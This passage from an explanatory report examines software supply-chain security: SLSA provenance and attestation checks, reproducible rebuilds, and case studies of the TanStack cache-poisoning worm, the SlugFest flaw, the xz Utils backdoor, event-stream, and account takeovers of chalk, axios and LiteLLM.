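A project on GitHub can reach L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own. This takes signing out of the developers' control, but users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Even L3 provenance describes only the build, so if a maintainer commits malware to the repository, the resulting package will still have accurate provenance.

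### Checking for the expected source

An attestation is of little use until somebody compares it with what the package's origin ought to be. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* recommends checking at least the builder, the project's official source repository and the type of build. A policy for `semver`, an npm package that compares version numbers, might look like this:

```
package:      semver
certificate:  issued by Sigstore's public authority
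builder:      GitHub Actions
repository:   npm/node-semver
workflow:     .github/workflows/release-integration.yml
file hash:    equal to the hash in the signed statement
otherwise:    refuse to install
```

The values come from Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance*, which runs the same check on version 7.6.3 with cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool. If the policy left out the repository and workflow lines, it would accept any package with a valid attestation from any GitHub project. The difference shows up when an attacker has stolen a maintainer's npm password:

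| Where the release came from | Rule: some valid attestation exists | Rule: expected repository and workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own release workflow | Accept | Accept |
| The thief's laptop, with no attestation | Refuse | Refuse |
| A workflow in the thief's own repository | Accept | Refuse |
| The thief's code, running inside the project's release workflow | Accept | Accept |

The attestation in the third row is genuine and correctly records that the package came from the thief's repository. Only a user who knows that `semver` should come from `npm/node-semver` will notice the problem. Neither rule helps in the last row.

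The team can look up the expected values in the project's documentation, or it can take them from the first release it installs and watch for changes. The second method assumes that the first release was genuine. Python's standard lockfile, `pylock.toml`, supports this method. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, a tool that writes the file also records each package's publisher, so a change of publisher shows up at the next update.

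A policy that copies too many details from that first release causes false alarms. A Sigstore certificate also contains the branch or tag from which the workflow ran, and many projects create a new tag for every version. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On Good Authority*, tested this on 165 npm and PyPI packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. A policy that required the complete identity to stay the same would have raised an alarm for 75.8% of them. Ignoring the branch or tag cut that to 13.9%, and comparing only the repository cut it to 7.9%. However, a policy that compares only the repository would also accept a release from any other workflow in it, including one that an attacker had added. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the same repository and workflow, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that release from several branches.

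### Does the evidence separate good releases from bad?

The same study began in June 2026 with the broader question of whether a sudden change in how a project publishes is a sign of trouble. Its first version covered 45,812 releases of 942 packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io, RubyGems and Java's Maven Central. It compared each release with the previous one, looking for changes in the publisher, repository, workflow, provenance or signing key. Its rules flagged 204 of the 43,100 comparisons.

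Three practitioners judged a sample of releases without knowing which ones the rules had flagged. They thought 20 of the 30 flagged releases and none of the 30 unflagged ones deserved immediate review, so the flags matched what experienced people find suspicious. But none of the 204 flagged releases was a known malicious version, partly because registries delete malicious versions, which then go missing from the data.

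A revised version in October 2026 addressed that problem by reconstructing attacks, and measured adoption more carefully. Among npm packages with regular releases, 51.4% of popular ones and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones had Sigstore-signed provenance. These figures exclude the many packages that are no longer updated. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covered entire registries and found attestations on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

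The October version also tested pnpm's optional `no-downgrade` setting, which refuses a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release. In pnpm 10, a release through a trusted publisher ranks above one with provenance alone, which ranks above one with neither. Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks involving stolen credentials. It flagged 17, from five attacks. The packages in the other seven attacks had never had any provenance, so there was nothing to downgrade from.

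The result for those 17 also depends on Santos-Grueiro's assumption that the malicious releases had no attestations. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding attestations. For 13 of the 15, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough, because pnpm checked only whether provenance existed.

In a larger count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, 17.5% had earlier evidence. The uncertainty range is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%, because a few big campaigns dominate the sample.

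The rule also blocks legitimate releases. With the setting on, pnpm 10 could not install the latest version of 16 out of 1,000 popular packages and 76 out of 997 recently updated ones. One release, `semver` 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. In June 2023 the project had fixed a security flaw in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. A month later a maintainer applied the same fix to the older version 6 and published it by hand, without provenance. Because the provenance was missing, pnpm reported a "possible package takeover" and blocked the security fix.

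The axios attack shows why better tuning won't solve this. The maintainers had published axios 0.30.3 by hand, without provenance, and the attacker published 0.30.4 the same way from the same account. A rule that blocks 0.30.4 on this evidence will also block 0.30.3. Comparing releases only with others in the same version line lets through `semver` 6.3.1 and axios 0.30.3, but it also lets through 0.30.4. The only difference the registry showed was that the attacker had changed the account's email address, which an attacker could leave alone.

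Projects can remove the ambiguity by publishing everything through the same workflow. In April 2026 the maintainers of `uuid`, a package that generates unique identifiers, applied one security fix to three older versions. They published two through their trusted publisher and one by hand, and pnpm blocked only the one published by hand. Five days later they released that fix again through the workflow, and pnpm accepted it.

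### Which tools check by default?

npm checks the lockfile's hashes on every install, but it leaves signatures and provenance to a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. npm notes that users must install the packages before they run it. By then, any install script that the project has approved has already run. The documented command also checks that attestations are valid without asking which repository the user expects, so it applies the weaker of the two rules above.

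PyPI, the package registry, verifies attestations at upload, and PEP 740 deliberately makes no recommendation on whether pip, Python's standard installer, should verify them again. That leaves users relying on PyPI. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest registry that can alter a package could also alter or drop its attestations.

pnpm's downgrade rule is off unless a team turns it on, and it doesn't verify signatures in any case. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET, has added its own signature to packages since 2019, but McCann reports that installers don't insist on it by default. The systems that do check automatically are mostly the ones with a simpler promise to keep. Go compares hashes with its public log, and Debian's installer checks the signed list of packages. Both confirm that the user has received the official file, and neither examines which source code it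 came from.

### Rebuilding the package

Someone else can test a package's link to its source, without trusting the original build, by fetching the source, building the package again and comparing the two files. A build is *reproducible* if the same source, tools and instructions always give an identical file. If an attacker tampers with the project's build server, or uploads a doctored file with a stolen password, a clean rebuild will differ from the published file. In the axios case, a rebuild from the public repository should have exposed the extra line in the attacker's manifest.

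The rebuilder has to know which commit, tools and commands the maintainer used, and registries such as npm don't keep a full record. Solarin and colleagues measured the effect of these gaps in August 2026. They call a package *verifiable* if an outsider can recover enough of this information from public sources to rebuild it. Their automated tool tried to rebuild the latest release of 34,005 packages in four registries. A rebuild counted as a match if the rebuilt and published files were identical, if they held identical contents in a slightly different archive, or if they differed only in material that never runs, such as documentation and certain metadata.

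For packages without provenance, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Overall share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It somewhat overstates how well the registries do, because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository, which make up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. A better tool might verify more, though. Rust's crates.io does best partly because each package file contains the identifier of its source commit.

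Unpredictable builds were a minor problem. When the tool built the same package twice, it got identical files at least 93% of the time. Most failures came from missing information. For example, the maintainers of the Python package `tidesurf` had built it with version 3.2.3 of a code generator, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6 because the project had not specified an exact version. Other release workflows generated extra files or edited the source just before publishing.

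Provenance itself adds little when verifying packages by rebuilding them. For npm packages with provenance, 73.2% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, a much higher share than for packages without it. But rebuilding the same packages without using the provenance worked almost as well, reducing the share verified by at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of the advantage therefore came from the tidier habits of projects that adopt provenance. The record also sometimes gives the wrong commit. This happens when a workflow changes the version number, commits the change and then publishes, because the provenance lists the commit that started the workflow.

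Few users will rebuild packages themselves, so in practice this check depends on independent rebuilders that publish their results. Google's OSS Rebuild does this for popular packages on npm, PyPI and crates.io, and people step in when the automation fails. Solarin and colleagues compared it with their own tool on 600 widely used packages. Their tool verified 55% of them and Google's verified 26%, but on the npm packages Google's already supported, it verified 46% and theirs verified 39%. The researchers ran both tools themselves and tested only one version of Google's, so the results may understate its performance. Neither tool could verify 39% of the 600 packages.

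A match between the rebuilt and published packages is good evidence that nobody inserted anything between the source and the registry. It can't reveal malware in the public source, and Solarin and colleagues caution that the differences their loosest standard ignores may not all be harmless. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because an innocent change of tool version can look the same as tampering until someone examines the files. A team that required a successful rebuild would have to reject nearly three quarters of the npm packages in the table.

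## How was malware published with valid signatures?

If an attacker's code runs inside a project's own release workflow, the resulting package can be malicious and still have accurate provenance. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a family of free JavaScript packages for building web applications. An attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, with valid attestations. One of the 42, `@tanstack/react-router`, gets over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026). The malicious axios versions published six weeks earlier reportedly had no attestations.

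On the day of the attack, TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, published an account of it, which traeai's *Postmortem* reprints. The account lists events in order, with UTC times almost to the minute.

### How an outsider's code reached the release workflow

Anyone on GitHub can copy a public repository (a fork), change the copy and ask the original project to accept the changes (a pull request). Most projects test pull requests automatically, which means running code from strangers. GitHub's normal trigger for these tests gives the code few rights, and projects can require a maintainer to approve a newcomer's tests before they run. A second trigger, `pull_request_target`, gives the workflow the original repository's rights and skips that approval. It is safe for tasks such as labelling a pull request, because they don't run the submitted code.

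TanStack used the second trigger for a workflow that measured how a change would affect the size of its packages. To do this, the workflow had to build the submitted code, which meant running it.

The attacker forked TanStack's repository on 10 May and renamed the fork `configuration` so that it would not show up in a search for copies. The next morning they opened a pull request called "WIP: simplify history build". The ordinary tests did not run because nobody approved them, but the size check started automatically and, at 11:11, built a version containing the attacker's code.

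The code changed the repository's cache, a store of downloaded packages that workflows reuse to save time. By 11:29 it had saved altered files where the release workflow would later look for them. Two minutes later the attacker removed all changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, so anyone who opened the request that afternoon would have seen no changed files.

Whoever wrote the size check had tried to prevent this by splitting the workflow in two and giving the half that ran outsiders' code read-only permissions. But Linsley explains that GitHub saved cache files with a separate internal token, which those permissions did not restrict. Workflows started by `pull_request_target` also shared a cache with the main branch, where TanStack made its releases.

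### Publishing from a run that failed

Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix from another contributor. The merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's files. The files read the workflow's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. The first batch arrived at 19:20:39. A second merge had started another release run, which loaded the same cache, and the second batch arrived at 19:26:14.

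The workflow never reached its own publishing step, because the tests had failed. npm still accepted the malware because TanStack had registered this workflow as a trusted publisher and the token was genuine. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker hadn't stolen a stored npm password or edited the release workflow.

The same token was enough to get a signing certificate from Sigstore. SLSA reports that the attestations named the correct builder, repository, workflow and branch, and were indistinguishable from those on TanStack's real releases. A team using the stricter of the two rules compared earlier, which requires the expected repository and workflow, would have accepted all 84 versions.

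### The spread to other projects

The malware ran when an infected package was installed and, like the original Shai-Hulud worm, used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's other packages. Snyk counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in this wave, including packages from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that the worm also reached PyPI. Security firms call it Mini Shai-Hulud and attribute it to a group known as TeamPCP.

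Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* lists OpenAI and Mistral AI as breached.

Removing the package did not remove the malware. According to Snyk, it copied itself into the project settings of VS Code, a code editor, and Claude Code, a coding agent, so it ran again when the developer used them. It also installed a monitor that would erase the user's home folder if the stolen GitHub token stopped working. Victims therefore had to disable the monitor before revoking the token, although revoking stolen credentials is normally the first step.

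TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. Linsley says the warning came about 20 minutes after publication, but in the timeline it came at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch. The maintainers couldn't remove most of the packages, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove packages that others depend on. Instead, they marked the versions as deprecated and asked npm to delete the files. Linsley says this policy adds hours during which people can still install the malware. Nobody at TanStack knew how many people had installed it.

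### Did Level 3 provenance fail?

TanStack credited the security company StepSecurity with finding the attack. In one of the first analyses, *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, StepSecurity's Ashish Kurmi (2026) called it the first documented npm worm to publish malicious packages with valid attestations. Kurmi and Snyk both described those attestations as SLSA Build Level 3. Tenable said the campaign proved "that process integrity controls can be defeated".

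The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform had only met Level 2. Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from influencing another through a shared cache, so the project concludes that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the cache poisoning and therefore the attack.

SLSA is right to put the provenance at Level 2. The provenance record that Kurmi reproduces lists a format, a repository, a workflow and a builder, but no level. To find the level, a user has to know how the builder works, and GitHub's standard builder let a pull request alter files that a release would use. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* also assigns Level 2 to a similar GitHub feature when it is used by itself.

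The claim that Level 3 would have stopped the attack is partly true by definition, since a platform that allows cache poisoning can't be Level 3. It is less clear whether TanStack could easily have reached that level. GitHub's route to Level 3 is to move the build into a shared workflow, but a project that did this and kept loading the same cache would presumably still have run the attacker's files. SLSA's advice is to choose a builder that separates the caches itself and keeps the signing identity out of the build's reach.

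Kurmi and SLSA agree on the more important point, that provenance identifies the pipeline that produced a package but can't show whether the pipeline was behaving as its owners intended. The attack therefore shows that a valid attestation is not evidence of safe code. TanStack's releases never had Level 3 isolation, so the attack doesn't show that such isolation is useless.

According to Linsley's postmortem, TanStack's trusted-publisher setting already named the release workflow on the main branch. Snyk, however, said the setting had accepted the whole repository, and that limiting it to one workflow and branch would have been secure. Such a limit is still sensible, since it stops an attacker from publishing through another workflow. It would not have helped here, because the attacker's code was running in the permitted workflow.

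### Signs outside the attestation

Other evidence did distinguish the malicious packages from TanStack's real ones:

| Check | What it would have found |
|---|---|
| Expected repository and workflow | Nothing wrong |
| Review records for the source code | Probably nothing wrong, since nobody merged the attacker's code |
| Outcome of the workflow run | Both publishing runs had failed |
| Comparison with the previous release | In one package, the download grew from 190 KB to 905 KB |
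| Clean rebuild from the named source | The published package contained malware that the rebuild lacked |

The second row covers the Source Track, a newer part of SLSA that records how a change entered the repository and who reviewed it. SLSA recommends checking these records alongside build provenance. They could expose an attacker who slips malicious code past a project's reviewers, but the TanStack attacker didn't need to do that. The changes that started the two release runs were legitimate.

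The failed runs were a much clearer warning, but standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. npm could not have used this check to refuse the uploads because, by Linsley's timeline, the first batch arrived eight seconds before its run ended and the second arrived six seconds before. Instead, npm or a user's own tools would have to look up the result after the run ended and before anyone installed the package.

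The idea SLSA has published would also have depended on a mistake by the attacker, whose malware broke TanStack's tests. Linsley counts this as luck, because a more careful attacker could have stayed hidden for hours longer. Now that the idea is public, attackers have a reason to make sure the tests pass.

Comparing a release with the previous one has a similar weakness, since an attacker can write smaller malware. In this case the difference was hard to miss. Kurmi found a 2.3 MB file that was not in TanStack's list of files to publish, and a new dependency in the manifest. The dependency's address appeared to point to TanStack's repository, but its code was in the attacker's fork. GitHub makes the commits in a project's forks available through the original project's address, so someone skimming the manifest could easily have taken the dependency for TanStack's own code.

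An independent rebuild is the hardest of these checks to evade. SLSA points out that an independent rebuilder doesn't share the original project's cache, so the altered files would not have reached it. But as described earlier, many npm packages can't yet be rebuilt closely enough for a mismatch to be strong evidence of tampering.

### GitHub's repairs, and two more cases

The attack combined three weaknesses that were already public. Linsley stresses that none was enough by itself, so fixing any one would have stopped the attack. GitHub addressed two of them in June.

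On 18 June, GitHub (2026) released a new version of its standard tool for fetching source code into a workflow. By default, it blocks the most common ways of fetching an outsider's code into a workflow that has the repository's rights. Maintainers can turn the protection off, and workflows that fetch code by other means may still be exposed.

The second change came eight days later, when GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can start may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Under this rule, TanStack's size check could still have run the attacker's code, but it could not have saved the altered files where the release workflow would find them. This is probably the stronger fix, because it doesn't rely on every project to write its workflows correctly.

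The third weakness is harder to remove because a release workflow needs permission to publish, and malicious code that gets into the workflow by some other route may be able to use that permission. Linsley complained that, once a project has set up trusted publishing, nobody has to review individual releases. In May, GitHub introduced staged publishing for npm, which holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This would have given TanStack's maintainers a chance to question why 84 versions were awaiting approval even though their workflow had failed. But staged publishing is optional, and it does little good if a maintainer approves releases out of habit.

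TanStack also made its own changes, emptying its caches, removing the unsafe workflow pattern and pinning the outside components its workflows use to exact versions, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The team also discussed whether to stop accepting pull requests from outsiders. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that they agreed least on this proposal, because many open-source maintainers start out by sending a pull request.

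Malware with valid attestations appeared again within weeks, in packages from the software company Red Hat in June. In August, after both of GitHub's June changes, it appeared in OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for calling web services.

### SlugFest: trusting a name that can change hands

The TanStack attacker had to get code into the real project's workflow. A separate flaw in npm's trusted publishing could have let an attacker publish from a repository that the maintainer no longer owned. The company Bloom Security found the flaw, named it SlugFest and reported it to GitHub on 6 June 2026. A slug is a repository's address on GitHub, made up of the owner's and repository's names.

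GitHub also gives every repository a number that stays the same if the owner renames or transfers it, and includes this number in the identity tokens it issues to workflows. But The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm checked only the repository's address, not its number, until the repository had successfully published a version of the package. Golan Myers of Bloom Security likened this to "a lock that checks the address on the door", because anyone who took over the address could pass the check.

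Suppose a maintainer registers `example-org/date-tools` as the trusted publisher for a package, but carries on publishing by hand. A year later the maintainer deletes the GitHub organisation and forgets to remove the registration. Somebody else can then claim the name `example-org` and create a new repository called `date-tools`. When a workflow there tries to publish the package, npm accepts the release because the repository's address matches the registered one.

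The new owner would not need to steal a password or run code in anyone else's workflow. The attestation would also be valid and would name the address that the real maintainer had registered, so a user who checked only that address would find nothing wrong.

*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over this way, with a combined all-time total of over 10 million downloads. `@tanstack/react-router` alone gets about that many in a week. Still, a little-used package can matter if a maintainer of a popular one installs it, because malware could then steal that maintainer's credentials and spread.

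GitHub released its fix on 2 October, almost four months after the report. A new trusted-publisher registration now expires unless the repository publishes successfully within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the registration to the repository's permanent number, and after that it doesn't expire. To use a different repository, the maintainer must create a new registration, which has its own 48-hour limit.

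This deals with the main danger, which is that a registration sits unused for months and the repository's name becomes available in the meantime. npm still relies on the name for two days, so an attacker who could claim it in that time might still get in. The change also makes trusted publishing less convenient for maintainers who set it up well before their next release.

The fix applies only to npm's own check, not to the rules users write themselves. A policy that compares only the repository's name, like the `semver` example earlier, can still treat a new owner as the old one. A safer policy would also compare the permanent number wherever the attestation records it.

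The fix would not have stopped the TanStack attack either, because the repository was the right one. The October update also made npm reject tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, and The Hacker News notes that npm already rejected tokens from `pull_request_target` workflows. Neither restriction would have blocked the attacker, who waited for a maintainer to merge an ordinary change and took the token from the release run that followed.

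## How far can a maintainer's reputation be relied on?

A valid attestation shows which project published a package, but a team still has to decide whether to trust that project. Most teams decide by reputation. They look at how often people download the package, how many stars its GitHub repository has (similar to likes on social media), how old the project is, whether they recognize the maintainer's name, and who else uses the package.

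Relying on a maintainer's reputation is reasonable, partly because nobody can read everything. People publish over 30,000 packages a day on npm, according to GitHub. A clean record is also evidence of safety. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) notes that most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, so a team that avoids packages with no history avoids most of it. TechRadar's *GitHub is finally tightening up security around npm following multiple attacks* reports that even the first Shai-Hulud worm, in September 2025, led to the removal of just over 500 npm packages. That is about one in 7,000 of the packages on npm. Popular packages are probably at greater risk, because attackers prefer packages with many users.

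A maintainer's clean record is a good guide to the next release only if the same person still controls the package and still means well.

### A contributor who spent two years earning trust

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to it, after more than two years of useful work on the project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the case from public emails and the project's history.

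Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch to xz in October 2021, and the maintainer, Lasse Collin, began merging Jia Tan's work the following February. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that patches like Jia Tan's took years to get in, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz.

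The complaints grew sharper in June, when Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work because "the community desires more". A week later Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

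The journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses used in this campaign had never appeared anywhere else, even in leaked data. The complainers were probably invented to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and made a first release in March 2023.

A careful user would have seen nothing wrong in Jia Tan's record. Jia Tan wrote over 500 patches across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits and concluded that such an attacker is still hard to tell from an enthusiastic volunteer.

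The backdoor in xz targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified it to work with a system component called systemd. Systemd's library loaded the xz library, so the backdoor reached OpenSSH as a transitive dependency. It let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

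Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts. Most of it went into the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression project needs many odd and damaged files for its tests, and nobody can review these by reading them. The second part was a changed build script that extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library. Freund (2024) explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the crucial line was in the release archives but not in the public source.

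Anyone who built xz directly from the repository therefore got a harmless library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but such release archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks. A signature would not have helped either, because Jia Tan was authorized to make the release.

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, and within three days Jia Tan was emailing a Fedora developer to get it adopted. A memory-checking tool then began to report errors in the code that started the backdoor. Separately, systemd's developers merged a change that stopped their library from loading xz, which would have cut off the backdoor's route to OpenSSH. Jia Tan fixed the errors, gave a misleading explanation for the change, released 5.6.1 on 9 March and pressed Linux distributions to adopt it. More people with no other trace online supported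 the request.

Andres Freund, a developer who wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher", found the backdoor because logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time. Failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and he traced the delay to xz. He told Debian on 28 March and warned the public the next day. The bad versions had been out for about five weeks and had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might well have reached ordinary servers.

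### A package given away

Jia Tan worked for more than a year to get control of xz. The attacker in the 2018 event-stream case mostly had to ask.

event-stream helps JavaScript programs process data piece by piece. It had over two million downloads a week, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*, and 3,931 other packages used it. Its author, Dominic Tarr, owned 422 npm packages and no longer used this one. When a stranger called right9ctrl emailed to offer help, Tarr handed over the publishing rights.

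Dominic Tarr explains in *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) that sharing rights with contributors had been common practice since npm's early days. He had written event-stream for fun, and once the fun stopped, he wrote, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". At the time, right9ctrl seemed to be trying to help.

Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) gives the sequence that followed:

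| Date in 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A user publishes `flatmap-stream`, a small, harmless package |
| 9 September | right9ctrl releases event-stream 3.3.6, which depends on `flatmap-stream` |
| 16 September | right9ctrl releases event-stream 4.0.0, which no longer does |
| 5 October | `flatmap-stream` 0.1.1 appears, with malware in it |
| 29 October | A developer reports an odd warning in another package |
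| 20 November | Another developer recognises an attack |
| 26 November | npm removes the malware |

This order of events helped the attacker avoid detection. A review of event-stream 3.3.6 and its new dependency in September would have found nothing malicious, and the newest version did not include the dependency. But projects that still used 3.3.6 picked up the infected `flatmap-stream` at their next fresh install.

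The malware was also hard to read because most of it was encrypted. It tried the description of the project being built, which npm makes available to running code, as the key. Only "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet", the description of an app called Copay, worked, so the malware did nothing in any other project. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that inside Copay the malware looked for accounts with more than 100 bitcoin, or 1,000 of the related currency Bitcoin Cash, and stole their private keys. Copay confirmed that it had shipped the malicious code in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

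Snyk counted 8 million downloads, but the malware was designed in such a way that very few of them could have led to a theft. Like the xz backdoor, the malware was discovered by accident. The attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which produced the warning that the developer reported in October. By then Tarr no longer had any rights to the package, so he could not remove the bad version.

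### Real maintainers, stolen accounts

In other cases the maintainer was trustworthy, but an attacker took over the account. Josh Junon maintained `chalk`, which colours text in a terminal window, and `debug`, which the small project described earlier included only because Express depends on it. In September 2025 Junon received an email that appeared to come from npm and asked him to reset his two-factor authentication, the second check that a website makes after the password. The link led to `npmjs.help`, which did not belong to npm. The security company Upwind reports that the attacker collected his username, password and a one-time code that was still valid, then used them to take over the account.

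At about 13:00 UTC on 8 September, the attacker began publishing infected versions of 18 packages. The malware ran in web browsers and was designed to steal cryptocurrency. Upwind says the infected versions stayed available for about two hours, a little less than BeyondMachines reported. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido warned Junon on Bluesky about an hour after the first ones appeared. Junon apologised at once, in a post quoted in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*: "Not like me; have had a stressful week." The security company Wiz estimated that the compromised packages affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*.

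The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared a week later and automated most of the manual work. It sent stolen credentials to a server the attacker controlled, according to Cybersecurity Help's *GitHub to update npm publishing after major supply chain attack*. It also spread through each victim's other packages, so trust in one maintainer helped it reach the next.

The attacker behind the axios compromise in March 2026 took much more trouble over a single person, the lead maintainer Jason Saayman, whose account Solar Designer quotes. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. It had channels full of LinkedIn posts and presumably fake profiles of the company's staff and of other open-source maintainers. Saayman then joined a Microsoft Teams video meeting with what seemed to be several people. He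 saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, thinking it was part of Teams, and the attacker gained remote control of the machine.

axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. The first bad version went up at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and within an hour people were reporting it on the project's GitHub page. The attacker, who controlled Saayman's GitHub account too, deleted their reports. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, noticed, alerted the community at 01:38 and contacted npm directly. npm removed the versions at 03:15.

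A week before the axios attack, attackers took over LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many companies' AI models in the same way. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system automatically ran the newest version of a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had compromised. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived credentials that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. This let the attackers publish in LiteLLM's name without having to deceive a maintainer.

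Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, write that the two malicious versions were up for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because, by its timings, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload. Over the full 2 hours 32 minutes, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installs fetched the latest version because nothing held them to an older one.

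The LiteLLM malware was also found partly by luck. The security firm FutureSearch discovered it after a plugin in the AI code editor Cursor brought in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Without the bug, it would have run unnoticed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the owner's account then closed the public warning as "not planned", while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. As with axios, stealing a maintainer's account also gave the attackers some control over the place where users would look for warnings.

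| Case | How the attacker got the right to publish | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| xz Utils, 2024 | Earned it as a contributor | About 5 weeks |
| event-stream, 2018 | Asked for it | About 7 weeks |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Phished a password and one-time code | About 2 hours |
| axios, 2026 | Took control of the maintainer's computer | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Stole credentials from the build system | About 2.5 hours |

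Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but there are plausible reasons why attacks through stolen accounts were discovered in hours rather than weeks. The account's rightful owner, and often colleagues, can notice the problem and raise the alarm. In the xz and event-stream cases, the attacker was the person users would have asked about anything suspicious. Security companies also watch npm and PyPI much more closely now than they did in 2018.

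### A North Korean group

Amazon has linked several of the account thefts to one group tied to North Korea, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. According to MeriTalk's *Amazon links North Korea to open source software attacks*, Amazon announced on 29 July 2026 that the group had compromised chalk, debug and axios and, in March 2025, a little-used package called `typo-crypto`. The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says* notes that Google and Microsoft had already blamed North Korean hackers for the axios attack, but nobody had publicly tied them to the earlier ones.

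Amazon has "medium confidence" in the link, which it based on reused code, similar techniques and the servers that the malware contacted. It thinks `typo-crypto` was a rehearsal because few people downloaded it. On 11 August it corrected the report to clarify that the group had tricked a maintainer only in the other three cases. The report mentions xz as an earlier example of a patient attack but does not attribute it to the group.

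If Amazon is right, the volunteers who maintain these packages face professional, government-backed thieves. The Record puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at over $2 billion, so two weeks spent impersonating a company is little work for the possible gain. Amazon also describes attackers who publish a useful package of their own, then fix bugs and gain users for weeks or months before they add anything harmful.

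### Stars and downloads for sale

An attacker can buy some signs of a good reputation. Sellers offer GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, through websites, messaging apps and online shops. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for fake stars in records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

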